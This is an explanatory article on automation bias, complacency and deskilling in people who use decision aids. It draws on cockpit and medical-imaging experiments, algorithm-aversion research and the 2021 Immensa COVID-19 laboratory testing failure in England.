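# Over-reliance on automated systems and the loss of human skill: evidence from automation research, the COVID-19 pandemic and AI

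## What are automation bias, complacency and deskilling?

Automation bias is the tendency to favour an automated system's output over contrary evidence, including one's own judgement. Complacency is checking a system less when it has usually worked. Deskilling is the loss of a skill because a system now does the work. Psychologists and engineers have long studied these problems in aircraft cockpits and industrial control rooms, where a person watches a machine do most of the job and has to step in when it fails. Doctors and computer scientists now study them in people who use artificial intelligence (AI).

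The automated systems discussed here are decision aids, meaning anything that gives a person a recommendation, an alert or a reading to act on. They do not have to contain AI. Examples include satnavs, lateral flow tests (rapid COVID-19 tests that people read at home within about half an hour) and PCR tests (laboratory tests for viral genetic material, which the UK used to confirm lateral flow results).

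### The errors people make with an aid

A writer who lets the spell-checker change the surname "Thomsen" to "Thomson" has made a commission error, because she acted on a wrong recommendation. If she sends a letter with "form" in place of "from" because the spell-checker did not underline it, she has made an omission error, which means missing a problem because the system did not flag it.

Automation bias and complacency can both lead to such errors. A driver who sees a "road closed" sign but follows the satnav past it shows automation bias, because he discounted contrary evidence. A complacent driver has stopped looking for signs. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, describe how Tesla's then president, Jon McNeill, tested Autopilot in 2016 and reported that he had driven past his exits because he was busy with emails and calls. They also describe a much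 worse case of bias, in which the UK Post Office's faulty accounting system led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 sub-postmasters, the people who run local branches. People accepted the system's figures despite substantial evidence that the figures were wrong, and even though they implied that hundreds of postmasters had turned to theft.

Over-reliance means following a decision aid when it is wrong. Many writers use the term interchangeably with automation bias, including Ashktorab, Desmond and colleagues (2025) in *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation*. The terms are worth distinguishing because a bias is a disposition, while over-reliance is something an observer can count. Even a person with no bias will sometimes over-rely, because some wrong advice looks right to anyone.

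Under-reliance, the opposite failure, is rejecting or ignoring an aid when it is right, as when a walker leaves the umbrella at home despite a correct forecast of rain. One source is algorithm aversion, in which people prefer human judgement to an algorithm that performs better, typically after seeing the algorithm err. For example, a commuter might abandon a route planner after one traffic jam and go back to guessing, which leads to slower routes on average. Appropriate reliance is following the aid when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong.

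### Trust is an attitude, reliance is a behaviour

A person can trust an aid without relying on it, or rely on it without trusting it. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, define trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help someone reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they are vulnerable. In their account, beliefs about the system shape this attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention becomes behaviour if circumstances allow. An operator may trust an automatic controller but have no time to switch it on, or find that switching it on takes more effort than it saves. A clerk who thinks poorly of the office software will still use it all day if her employer insists. A survey that finds high trust in an app therefore does not show how many people relied on it, or whether they were right to.

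Lee and See also describe three ways in which trust can match or fail to match a system. Calibration is how closely the level of trust matches what the system can do. People overtrust a system when their trust exceeds its capabilities and distrust it when their trust falls short of them. Resolution is how much trust changes when capability changes. Someone who trusts a weather app's forecast for ten days ahead as much as its forecast for tomorrow shows poor resolution. Specificity is whether trust is placed in the right part of the system, as when a driver trusts a satnav's distances more than its arrival times.

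### Use, misuse, disuse and abuse

*Humans and Automation* (Parasuraman and Riley, 1997) sorted the ways people deal with automation into four categories that researchers still cite. *Use* is the operator's voluntary decision to switch automation on or off. *Misuse* is over-reliance, which shows up as failures of monitoring or biased decisions. Lee and See describe misuse as an inadvertent failure. One of their examples is the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground because its crew did not intervene when the automated navigation system malfunctioned.

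*Disuse* is the neglect or under-use of automation. Parasuraman and Riley say false alarms are a common cause, because designers often set an alarm's sensitivity without considering how rare the danger is. Suppose a household alarm is meant to detect a fault that occurs on 10 days in 10,000. If it catches 9 of the 10 and goes off wrongly on only 1 per cent of the other days, it will still give about 100 false alarms and 9 true ones. A family that learns from experience that most of the alarms are false will be right, but if they ignore every alarm, they will eventually ignore a real fault, with bad results.

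*Abuse* occurs when designers automate a function, and managers install it, without due regard for the effect on human performance, so that the operator's job becomes whatever tasks are left over. Parasuraman and Riley add that abuse can promote both misuse and disuse. The Post Office prosecutions partly fit this description, as Kahn and colleagues quote a researcher on the case who blamed management and not the technology. The possibility of abuse is a reason to ask who arranged the work when reading a study of "user error".

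### Why following an aid is not in itself an error

In a hypothetical example, a person and an automated aid separately judge whether each of 100 emails is fraudulent or genuine. The person judges 70 correctly and the aid 80. The person is right on 12 of the 20 emails that the aid gets wrong. Both are therefore right on 58 emails, only the aid is right on 22, and neither is right on 8.

| | Aid right | Aid wrong | Total |
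|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone right | 58 | 12 | 70 |
| Person alone wrong | 22 | 8 | 30 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

If she always follows the aid, she scores 80, compared with 70 on her own. If she overrides it in exactly the 12 cases where she is right and it is wrong, she scores 92. She and the aid both get the remaining 8 wrong.

She may fall short of 92 because she can see only that she and the aid disagree, not which of them is right. They disagree in 34 cases, and the aid is right in 22 of them, so with nothing else to go on, her best policy is to defer to it every time. Well-calibrated trust doesn't improve on this. She may know that the aid is right four times in five, trust it to that degree, and still score 80. To gain the other 12 points, she has to tell good advice from bad in each case. For this reason, *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) adopts a definition of appropriate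 reliance as the ability to make that distinction and act on it.

Experimenters usually ask a person for an answer, show them the advice, and then ask for a final answer. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) traces much of this work to older research on how a "judge" uses advice from a human "advisor". The simplest measure is the switch fraction, the share of initial disagreements in which the person switches to the aid's answer. When the answer is a number, researchers use the weight of advice, which is how far the person moves towards the advice as a fraction of the initial gap. Someone who guesses 100 sweets in a jar, sees an estimate of 200 and settles on 150 has moved halfway, a weight of 0.5.

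These measures describe how much people rely on an aid, but not whether they should have. Suppose Anna and Ben both have the abilities in the table, and both switch to the aid's answer in 24 of the 34 disagreements, a switch fraction of 0.71. Anna switches in 18 cases where the aid is right and 6 where it is wrong, and ends with 82 correct answers. Ben switches in 12 cases where the aid is right and 12 where it is wrong, and ends with 70, the same score he would have had without the aid.

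To tell Anna from Ben, a researcher has to split the disagreements by who was right. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) sets out the four possible outcomes. When the person starts wrong and the aid is right, changing the answer is correct AI reliance and keeping it is incorrect self-reliance. When the person starts right and the aid is wrong, keeping the answer is correct self-reliance and changing it is over-reliance. Two ratios follow, for which *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives equivalent formulas:

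$$\text{Relative AI-reliance} = \frac{\text{correct AI reliance}}{\text{correct AI reliance} + \text{incorrect self-reliance}}$$

$$\text{Relative self-reliance} = \frac{\text{correct self-reliance}}{\text{correct self-reliance} + \text{over-reliance}}$$

In the email example, the denominators are 22 and 12, so the final score is 58 plus 22 times the first ratio plus 12 times the second. The table below adds a sceptic, Carla, who accepts the aid's correction in only 11 of the 22 cases but keeps her own answer in 9 of the 12.

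| Behaviour | Relative AI-reliance | Relative self-reliance | Correct out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the aid | 0 | 1 | 70 |
| Ben | 0.55 | 0 | 70 |
| Carla | 0.50 | 0.75 | 78 |
| Follows every time | 1 | 0 | 80 |
| Anna | 0.82 | 0.50 | 82 |
| Overrides in exactly the 12 cases | 1 | 1 | 92 |

Carla catches three-quarters of the errors she could have caught, but still does worse than someone who follows the aid blindly. Training blind followers to use the aid as she does would sharply reduce over-reliance but make the results worse.

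These ratios count over-reliance only in the 12 cases where the person began with the right answer. Some of the studies that Ashktorab and colleagues survey instead count all the wrong advice that people followed, whatever they thought beforehand. By that measure the ideal user, with her 92 correct answers, over-relies in 8 of 20 cases, or 40 per cent, because in those 8 she had no better answer of her own. Two studies can therefore report very different rates for the same behaviour. Asking for an answer before showing the advice also changes what people do. Ashktorab and colleagues describe earlier experiments that used this step as one way to reduce over-reliance, so a study that includes it may understate how much people over-rely when they see the advice first. All of these measures also require knowing the right answer, which people outside a laboratory may not learn until much later,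 if at all.

### Losing a skill and never gaining it

Anna can catch some of the aid's errors because she knows about fraudulent emails herself. Suppose that after some years with the aid, she would judge only 60 cases correctly on her own and avoid only 6 of the aid's 20 errors. If she follows the aid every time, she still scores 80, so anyone watching the results sees no change. But the best score she could get with the aid has dropped from 92 to 86, and if the aid breaks down, she scores 60. Researchers call that last figure unaided performance, which is how well a person does the task once the aid is gone.

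People can perform poorly without an automated system because they have lost a skill or because they never acquired it. Natali, Marconi and colleagues (2025), in *AI-induced Deskilling in Medicine*, distinguish deskilling from upskilling inhibition, which is failure to acquire a skill because a system does the work during training. A driver who used to know her way across the city but no longer does after years of using satnav has undergone deskilling. Her son, who has used satnav since his first driving lesson and never learned the streets, is an example of upskilling inhibition. Vaishya and Vaish (2026) express a similar concern about trainee surgeons in an opinion editorial, *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery*. They suggest that a resident who gets the fracture classification and the plan from an AI system may become very good at verifying answers without learning to produce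 one. To show deskilling, a researcher needs to know how well the same people performed before, whereas showing upskilling inhibition requires a comparison with people who trained without the aid.

Skill decay is broader than either, and means the decline of a skill through lack of practice, whatever the reason. People forget the French they learned at school, for example, even when no machine is involved. Natali and colleagues treat "skill decay" as another name for deskilling. That works well enough in a review of AI, but the broader sense is needed to cover a surgeon who is out of practice because her hospital has cancelled her operations.

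### Bainbridge's argument

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), by a psychologist at University College London, is the classic account of how over-reliance and lost skill reinforce each other. A designer who thinks of the operator as unreliable automates as much as possible and leaves the operator with the tasks that nobody could work out how to automate. These tasks are an arbitrary collection, but they always include monitoring the automatic system and, when it fails, taking over or calling someone who can.

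Operators need manual skill to take over from an automated system. An experienced plant operator moves a process to a new level smoothly and with few adjustments, while an inexperienced one makes the output swing around the target. Physical skills deteriorate without use, so an expert who has spent a long time monitoring may have become a novice again. Such an operator cannot easily tell whether an odd reading comes from the fault or from their own clumsy correction. They also take over when something has already gone wrong, which is when the job requires more skill than usual.

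It also requires knowledge. People quickly recall what they use often, and Bainbridge argues that they develop a working understanding of a process only by acting on it and seeing the results, and that classroom teaching is a poor substitute. They also need a picture of the plant's current state. Manual operators might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to form this picture, but an operator just summoned by an alarm does not have it. Bainbridge mentions a concern that the automated plants of her day depended on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have. This concern describes upskilling inhibition, which Natali and colleagues wrote about much later.

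Experiments on vigilance had found that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Plants therefore install alarms instead of relying on the operator to keep watch, but somebody still has to notice when an alarm fails. Making the operator keep a log doesn't solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Bainbridge considers another problem more serious. The owners install the computer because it does the job better than the operator, but then ask the operator to check it. Because he cannot follow its calculations in real time, he can only use the judgement the owners had found inadequate to decide whether its decisions look acceptable.

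She concludes that the most successful automation may need the greatest investment in human training, because a better system fails less often and so gives its operator less practice.

Bainbridge's five-page paper is about process plants, with some examples from flight decks, and some steps of its argument are better supported than others. She cites studies for the limits of vigilance and for the gap between experienced and inexperienced operators. She gives no rate for the decline of unused skills, so it is unclear from the paper how long a break has to last before it matters. She also cites a contrary result, in which pilots facing an aircraft emergency reported more planning with the autopilot on, presumably because it freed them to think. Natali and colleagues likewise accept that AI can be used for training, and they say evidence is lacking on how, when and for whom deskilling occurs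 in medicine.

They also found that some papers present over-reliance as the cause of deskilling and others as its consequence. Bainbridge's reasoning is consistent with both, since someone who always defers gets less practice and so has weaker grounds for refusing to defer. *The ironies of 'human factors'* (Hollnagel and Dekker, 2024) applies her sense of irony, a solution that increases the problem, to the remedies that engineers in her field rely on, namely training, procedures and design.

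### The pandemic as a test

The COVID-19 pandemic makes over-reliance on tools and loss of skill easier to see because the two often occurred separately, rather than together as in Bainbridge's control room. Many people started using new tools, such as home tests and phone apps, at the same time, and had to act on them under pressure with little experience of how they failed. Someone reading a lateral flow test at home had no skill at detecting the virus to lose. Others, such as surgeons whose operations were cancelled, stopped practising their work even though no machine had taken it over, so they had no aid to rely on.

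## How often do people follow wrong automated advice, and why?

Laboratory researchers, unlike those studying a pandemic, control when an aid fails and know the right answer. Their published error rates for people given wrong advice range from about 6 per cent to more than 80 per cent. Much of that variation comes from differences in what they count.

### Cockpit experiments from the 1990s

The two founding experiments are old. Volunteers used flight simulators on desktop computers, and their automated aids were simple monitoring routines that had little in common with present-day AI.

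Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, had 40 people fly a simulation for four 30-minute sessions. They steered by hand and managed the fuel while an automated routine checked for malfunctions, and they had to catch any it missed. The routine's detection rate was constantly high or constantly low for some people, and alternated between low and high every 10 minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, people with the constant routine were substantially worse at noticing its failures than people with the changeable one. The constant group included people whose routine was always poor, which suggests that consistency, as well as high reliability, made people less watchful. When monitoring was the only task, people caught failures very efficiently, however reliable the routine was.

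Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, compared people who had an automated aid with people who had none. Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, gives the details of what is evidently the same experiment. Eighty undergraduates used a joystick to track a moving target while they watched four gauges and a map. Over eight trials of about eight minutes each, 100 events, such as a gauge entering its red zone, required a button press. Half the students also had an aid that announced events and gave instructions for responding. It did not announce 6 of the 100 events and gave a wrong instruction for another 6. The experimenters warned these students that the aid could fail in both ways, but said that the gauges and map were always accurate.

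On average, the aided students missed 2.44 (41 per cent) of the 6 events that the aid did not flag, while the unaided students missed 0.18 (3 per cent) of the same events. The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 (65 per cent) of the 6 wrong instructions. Nearly a quarter followed all 6, and only one followed none.

Even so, the aided students did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100 against 83.68 for the unaided students. They got about 11 more right than the unaided students on the 88 events where the aid worked, and about 6 fewer on the 12 where it failed. According to the abstract of the 1999 paper, the unaided participants outperformed the others, which is true of the events where the aid failed but not of the total. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) said the disparity should cause alarm about cockpit design. Removing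 this aid would have lowered the students' scores, although in a real aircraft a few missed events could matter more than all the rest.

### Radiologists and pathologists

In a systematic review of automation bias in healthcare, Goddard and colleagues (2012) proposed counting "negative consultations", in which a clinician gives up a right answer for the aid's wrong one. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, put the rates in that review at 6 to 11 per cent across several medical disciplines. They also cite a pooled analysis in which wrong advice raised the likelihood of an incorrect clinical judgement by 26 per cent. If that is a relative increase, a clinician who would have made 20 errors in 100 cases would make about 25.

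Those effects are modest, and experiments with radiologists have produced much larger ones. In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* (Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues, 2023), six radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays in four sessions, at least a month apart, and said whether each patient needed a follow-up CT scan. Half the patients had lung cancer. The first session had no AI. In the other three, an experimenter read out results that the radiologists believed came from a commercial AI system. One of the researchers had written the results and made 12 of them wrong, labelling 4 cancers "normal" and 8 healthy patients "abnormal". These three sessions differed in whether the radiologists thought the AI result would stay on the patient's file, and in whether a box marked the suspicious area.

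| Condition | Cancers missed (4 cases labelled "normal") | Unneeded follow-up (8 cases labelled "abnormal") |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2.7% | 51.4% |
| AI result, not kept on file | 26.7% | 80.5% |
| AI result, kept on file | 33.0% | 86.0% |
| AI result, kept on file, with box | 20.7% | 80.5% |

Radiologists got about half of the cases in the right-hand column wrong without any AI, so over-reliance explains only the increase above that rate. They got the other 48.6 per cent right. When the result stayed on file without a box, unneeded follow-up rose by 34.6 percentage points, so the false "abnormal" label overturned at least 71 per cent of the correct decisions. The same calculation for missed cancers gives about 31 per cent. Radiologists may have found it easier to accept an unnecessary scan than to dismiss a tumour they could see.

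The estimates are imprecise. Bernstein and colleagues excluded one radiologist who had seen through the cover story, which left five people reading four missed-cancer cases, or 20 readings in each condition. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the 33.0 per cent figure is 21.5 to 46.9 per cent. However, they describe an older mammography study by Alberdi and colleagues that had a similar result. In that study, 46 per cent of unaided readings identified cancers that a computer aid had missed, compared with 21 per cent of readings by people who had seen the aid's output.

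In a larger experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists assessed 50 mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI system. Accuracy fell sharply when the suggestion was wrong, and the less experienced radiologists were more easily misled. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) calls this kind of evidence a "signal", meaning a result from a single study or from a design that cannot settle the question, such as a simulated reading exercise.

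Rosbach and colleagues used a working AI system instead of a sham one. They asked 28 pathology staff, more than half of whom had over 15 years' experience, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. At least two weeks later, the participants saw the same images again with the AI's estimate. The researchers counted an answer as correct if it fell on the right side of 25 per cent, the level needed for a type of DNA sequencing. In 38 of the 560 aided assessments, or 7 per cent, participants switched from a correct answer to a wrong one in line with the AI's estimate. In another 29, they followed the AI in correcting a wrong answer.

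By that yes-or-no measure, switching to the AI's side did slightly more harm than good, but the participants' estimates were closer to the truth on average when they had the AI. Many estimates moved nearer to the right percentage without crossing the threshold. Some of the 38 reversals may also have had nothing to do with the AI, because people who estimate the same image twice sometimes give different answers. A group that repeated the task without AI would have shown how many reversals happen for that reason.

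The 7 per cent is a share of all 560 assessments, including those where the AI was right. If the AI had been on the wrong side of the threshold in a quarter of the 560, for example, the same 38 reversals would be 27 per cent of the cases where it was wrong. Skitka's students obeyed 65 per cent of the wrong instructions, but if we divide by all 100 events, as Rosbach and colleagues do with their assessments, the students' rate is about 4 per cent. The pathologists and the students may therefore have behaved more alike than 7 and 65 per cent suggest. A hospital can use the rate across all cases to estimate how many extra errors to expect from a particular aid, and the rate across cases of wrong advice to judge how much protection a human check provides when the aid fails.

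### How realistic these experiments are

A sham aid lets researchers show every reader the same errors, which is hard to do with a real one. But the errors researchers invent may differ from those that software makes. The pathology experiment avoided this problem by using a real AI, though an unusually poor one. It was highly accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest, partly because those images came from different sources than the ones it was trained on.

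Readers who often see an aid fail may check it more carefully than they would at work, which could make the experiment understate over-reliance. But they also know that carelessness won't harm a patient, which could make it overstate over-reliance. Bernstein and colleagues add that their radiologists often took part on days set aside for research or administration and were probably less tired than on a clinical shift.

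The proportion of mammograms that show cancer also matters. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024), three radiologists read 758 mammograms, half of them from women with cancer, first without AI and then with a commercial AI system. With the AI, the share of cancers they caught fell from 81 to 75 per cent, as they missed 39 cancers they had caught without it and caught 16 they had missed. But the share of healthy women they correctly cleared rose from 67 to 86 per cent, with 71 fewer false recalls.

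The AI was set to be cautious about flagging cancer, as suits ordinary screening, and the radiologists moved towards its readings. They changed 168 readings from positive to negative, and about two-thirds of those changes were correct. The experiment had made them unusually ready to suspect cancer because the list contained so many cancers, and following the AI partly corrected this. The hospital's original screeners had correctly cleared 98 per cent of the same healthy women.

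Evidence from real screening is more encouraging. Sánchez describes a Swedish trial that randomly assigned more than 105,000 women to AI-supported or standard reading of their mammograms. Radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading, and had 44 per cent less reading to do. Some of them probably followed wrong advice at times, but not often enough to cancel the benefit. The reader experiments show that a wrong suggestion can mislead a specialist, but they are a poor guide to how often this happens in a clinic, where cancers and errors are rarer.

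### Where attention goes

Researchers first studied complacency in monitoring and automation bias in decision-making as separate topics. In *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey argue that both arise from how people allocate attention. They describe a loop, which can be illustrated by a hospital pharmacist using dose-checking software.

1. The pharmacist begins with some readiness to leave the software unchecked. This depends on how reliable and consistent it has been, on her attitude to technology, and on her confidence in her own judgement.
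2. A queue forms and the phone rings. She turns to the tasks that only she can do and gives less attention to the one the software is already doing.
3. She now looks at the original prescriptions less often, or looks at them without taking them in.
4. The software is usually right, so she saves effort and nothing goes wrong. She becomes readier to skip the next check, a process psychologists call learned carelessness.
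5. Eventually the software misses a dangerous dose or recommends a wrong one, and she makes an omission or a commission error.
6. If she discovers the mistake, her trust falls and she starts checking again. If she doesn't, she carries on as in step 4.

The correction in step 6 is weak when the aid is good, because users see fewer errors that remind them to check it. If errors are independent, someone using an aid that is right 99 per cent of the time has a 61 per cent chance of seeing no errors in 50 uses, compared with about 5 per cent for an aid that is right 94 per cent of the time. Kahn and colleagues cite research on driver-assistance systems in which misuse appeared after only a few encounters, and a study in which drivers who started with a capable system carried their trust over to others that might be less capable.

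This account explains why complacency in the 1993 experiment disappeared when people had nothing else to do. It fits the radiologists less well, since they had only one image to examine and no other task. Rosbach and colleagues cite other research that found automation bias in people doing a single task, which suggests that the difficulty of verifying the aid's output, such as checking whether a faint shadow is a tumour, may be enough to cause it.

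Later experiments suggest that some people who make commission errors skip part of the cross-checking, some look at the contradictory information without registering it, and some register it but give it too little weight. Inattention explains the errors of the first two groups, but the third group noticed the contradictory information and still followed the automated advice.

Parasuraman and Manzey also concluded that automation bias affected teams as well as individuals and that training could not prevent it. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick likewise found that two-person crews made as many errors as people working alone. But in their study, training people about automation bias reduced commission errors, though not omission errors. This is plausible because a wrong instruction gives a trained person a cue to check, while a silent failure gives none.

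### Effort, authority and blame

Two older explanations for why people side with an aid are that they use it as a shortcut to avoid the work of searching for information, and that they regard it as an authority that knows better than they do. These correspond roughly to the "cognitive heuristic" and "overtrust" accounts that Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026) discuss in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*.

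The behaviour of Skitka's students is evidence against the authority explanation. On average they underestimated their aid, guessing that it was right about 82 per cent of the time when the true figure was about 94 per cent. All of them also remembered correctly that the gauges were accurate. Yet when the aid and the gauges disagreed, they followed the aid about two times in three.

Saving effort explains this better, because reading an instruction on the screen took less effort than checking the gauges during a demanding tracking task. But if the aid had saved the students much effort, they would probably have tracked the target better or found the work easier, and they did neither. They may have saved only a brief glance at the gauges each time, too little to improve their tracking but enough to miss a reading that contradicted the aid.

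Bernstein and colleagues favour the authority explanation for their radiologists, who knew only that the system had performed well in general and had no infallible gauge to compare it with. Their results also suggest that fear of blame played a part. Radiologists ordered more unneeded follow-up when they thought the AI's result would be kept on file than when they thought it would be deleted (86.0 per cent against 80.5). A doctor who overrules an AI that turns out to be right may have to explain this in court, so it can be safer for the doctor to agree even when that is bad for the patient. However, the difference in missed cancers was not statistically significant, and the radiologists in the experiment did not face lawsuits.

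When the AI drew boxes around suspicious areas on some images, radiologists missed fewer of the wrongly labelled cancers, which had no boxes. This offers some support for the effort explanation, because the boxes may have saved effort that the radiologists could then put into the images without them. However, the session with boxes always came last, so practice may account for part of the improvement.

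### When people reject good advice

Other experiments have found that people can also be too reluctant to follow algorithms. Dietvorst and colleagues (2015), who introduced the term "algorithm aversion", asked people to choose between an algorithm's forecasts and a human's. Participants could earn more money if the forecasts they chose were more accurate. Some participants first watched the algorithm make forecasts, and so saw it make mistakes. They were less likely to choose it than people who had not watched, even if they had also seen it outperform the human.

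Logg and colleagues (2019) gave people numerical advice and told them it came from either an algorithm or a person. People moved further towards the same advice when they believed an algorithm had produced it, an effect called "algorithm appreciation". According to Rosbach and colleagues, the average weight of advice in that research was about 0.45, compared with about 0.30 in older studies of advice.

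These findings are compatible because the experiments differed. Dietvorst's participants saw the algorithm's errors before they chose, and had to commit to one source of forecasts. Logg's participants generally had not seen the algorithm's record, and could move part of the way towards its advice. Logg and colleagues also found that the preference for algorithms was weaker when people chose between an algorithm's estimate and their own than when they chose between an algorithm's and another person's. It was also weaker among people with forecasting expertise, who discounted the algorithm's advice and were less accurate as a result.

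A lack of feedback may explain why participants in the medical experiments deferred so much. The experimenter who read out the sham AI's results to Bernstein's radiologists did not know the right answers, so he could not tell them when the AI had erred. The radiologists might have suspected a mistake but, unlike Dietvorst's participants, could not see the system proved wrong. In Parasuraman and Manzey's loop, discovering an error makes people check again, but the radiologists rarely made that discovery. Aversion can be an overreaction to discovering an error, where people abandon an aid that they only needed to check more often.

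Moving towards an algorithm's advice can make a person's estimate more accurate. If two estimates are independent and about equally accurate, their average will usually be closer to the truth than either one, because some of their errors cancel. For example, if an image contains 30 per cent tumour cells, and the pathologist estimates 20 and the AI estimates 44, the average is 32. Rosbach and colleagues found that participants moved about halfway towards the AI's estimate on average. They interpret this as evidence of anchoring, the tendency to give too much weight to a figure one has just seen, but they also cite research that treats a weight of about 50 per cent as rational for independent advice. Participants also moved towards the AI's estimate when its advice was poor, though less far, and this is better evidence of a bias.

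### Time pressure and experience

Rosbach and colleagues gave their participants a 10-second countdown on half of the images, which raised the average weight of the AI's advice from 0.48 to 0.54. Right answers turned wrong in 19 out of 280 cases both with and without the countdown. These wrong answers missed the truth by an average of 28 percentage points with the countdown and 19 without. There were only 19 cases in each group, so a few difficult images could easily explain this difference.

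Rosbach and colleagues cite one earlier study in which people relied on automation more under time pressure and another in which they relied on it less. One possible reason is that time pressure leaves people less time both to check advice and to consult it. If the advice is already on the screen, accepting it is quickest, but if they have to open and read it, ignoring it may be quickest.

The evidence on experience is more consistent. In the pathology experiment, the weight participants gave the AI's advice, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.06 lower for each step up in experience, such as from under 5 years to between 5 and 10. The difference between the least and most experienced groups was therefore about 0.18, though only two participants had less than five years' experience. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues also cite reports that less experienced radiologists were more likely to follow wrong suggestions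 about mammograms.

This is compatible with Parasuraman and Manzey's conclusion that complacency and automation bias affect experts as well as novices, because experts can be less susceptible without being immune. Bernstein's radiologists were all qualified specialists, and wrong advice still affected them. Experience can also be a disadvantage when the aid is right, since it may lead people to discount good advice, as Logg's forecasters did.

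In the pathology experiment, participants who were more confident in their unaided estimates gave the AI slightly less weight, while those who were more confident in their aided estimates gave it more. Rosbach and colleagues suggest that feeling confident while using AI may increase dependence on it. It is just as plausible that dependence increases confidence, since people who have moved close to the AI's answer may feel surer because it now agrees with theirs.

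## Did the public trust COVID-19 tests and apps too much?

In September and October 2021, a faulty laboratory told roughly 40,000 infected people in England and Wales that they did not have COVID-19. Many of them had just tested positive on a lateral flow test and had to decide which result to believe. Some probably believed the wrong one, but the best-documented over-reliance was among the officials running the testing service, who suspected the lateral flow tests for weeks. People more often relied too little on the NHS COVID-19 app than too much. About half of adults did not have it, and fewer than half of the users it told to isolate said they had fully complied.

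### What went wrong at the laboratory

By September 2021, people in England could get free lateral flow tests to use at home. Official guidance was to confirm any positive result with a PCR test. People had to isolate if the PCR result was positive and could go out again if it was negative.

NHS Test and Trace, the government service that ran testing and contact tracing in England, sent some PCR samples to Immensa Health Clinic Limited, a private company with a laboratory in Wolverhampton. The laboratory began work under a new contract on 2 September. According to the UK government's *Final report of the Serious Untoward Incident investigation* (2022), the laboratory's staff set the wrong threshold for how much virus counted as positive. They therefore reported many infected people as negative until 12 October, when officials suspended testing there.

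The number of wrong results is an estimate. The laboratory carried out about 417,000 tests and reported about 9,000 positives. Officials projected from other test results that there should have been about 52,000, and announced the difference of 43,000. They later revised their estimate of the difference to about 39,000. On the original figures, the laboratory reported only about one in six of the positives it should have.

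### Who noticed, and why it took five weeks

The first recorded sign of a problem was at a school in Bristol, where 60 of the 62 people with positive lateral flow tests then had negative PCR results. A local public health team logged this on 8 September but did not tell the national team that handled testing incidents. Swindon's council reported the same pattern on 13 September, and by 16 September people were calling the national helpline about it.

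On 18 September James Beecher, a volunteer who helped run a community coronavirus group in Stroud, Gloucestershire, noticed that cases nearby had collapsed. According to BBC's *Immensa* (2022), they had dropped from more than 300 a day to about 100 without a lockdown to explain it. Beecher posted to his group that a testing laboratory might be at fault. He contacted Test and Trace on 30 September and got no concrete answer for over two weeks, according to the local news site Amplify Stroud (2021). The Bristol team had logged the conflicting results ten days before Beecher's post, contrary to Amplify Stroud's claim that local people spotted the failure before the authorities did. But Beecher suspected a laboratory sooner than national officials did.

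The national incident team opened a formal case on 22 September and concentrated on the lateral flow tests, which its clinical advisers had said were the most likely cause. That day, staff at a testing site in Weston-super-Mare emailed to say that their share of positive results had dropped since their samples started going to Immensa. The UK government investigators found no evidence that anyone looked into this. On 23 September a regional team sent slides listing three possible causes: the way people took their swabs, the lateral flow tests, and the PCR tests. The next day, NHS Test and Trace told clinical leads and other organisations that PCR was the "gold standard" and that the public and professionals should act on its results.

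An internal review later blamed the delay on the assumption that "whatever the problem, it could not possibly be the laboratories or PCR tests". Officials had some reason to assume this, since PCR is generally the more accurate kind of test, but a laboratory that uses it with the wrong threshold will still give wrong answers. In Lee and See's terms, the officials' trust lacked specificity, because they extended their confidence in PCR to every laboratory that performed it.

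They already had data that could have shown them they were wrong. A daily email listed the share of positive results at each laboratory. Immensa's share was below 1 per cent on most days, although the later projection implied it should have been about 12 per cent. It also jumped for a few days in late September, reaching 18.9 per cent before falling back to 0.4. The team that sent the email did not monitor these figures closely, because the share varies with who is being tested. Routine tests of healthy care-home staff, for example, produce fewer positives than tests of people with coughs. This variation is a good reason to be careful about interpreting a small difference between laboratories, but it does not justify overlooking one this large.

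The division of work made the error harder to find. One clinical team was responsible for samples before they reached the laboratory and after there was a result. A separate team was responsible for the laboratory's work, and it did not join the discussions until about 7 October. Concerns about patient confidentiality also delayed efforts to match individuals' lateral flow and PCR results. On 30 September the incident team received a small review that included seven people with conflicting results, two of whom had tested negative at Immensa and then positive at another laboratory. The investigators could not establish what anyone did in response to the review.

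In March 2021, when Immensa was working under an earlier contract, Public Health Wales had already warned NHS Test and Trace that the company was reporting suspiciously many positives among care-home staff. Test and Trace asked Immensa to explain and forwarded its reply to Wales without adding any analysis. Any error in that case would have been too many positives rather than too few, but the warning could have led officials to monitor the proportion of the laboratory's tests that came back positive.

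On 7 October, epidemiologists showed colleagues that the conflicting results were concentrated in the South West. A general weakness of lateral flow tests could not easily explain this, because people were using them all over the country. The next day, senior staff asked for an analysis of positive results by laboratory. It had taken them a month to request this, but by 12 October officials had found the problem and suspended Immensa.

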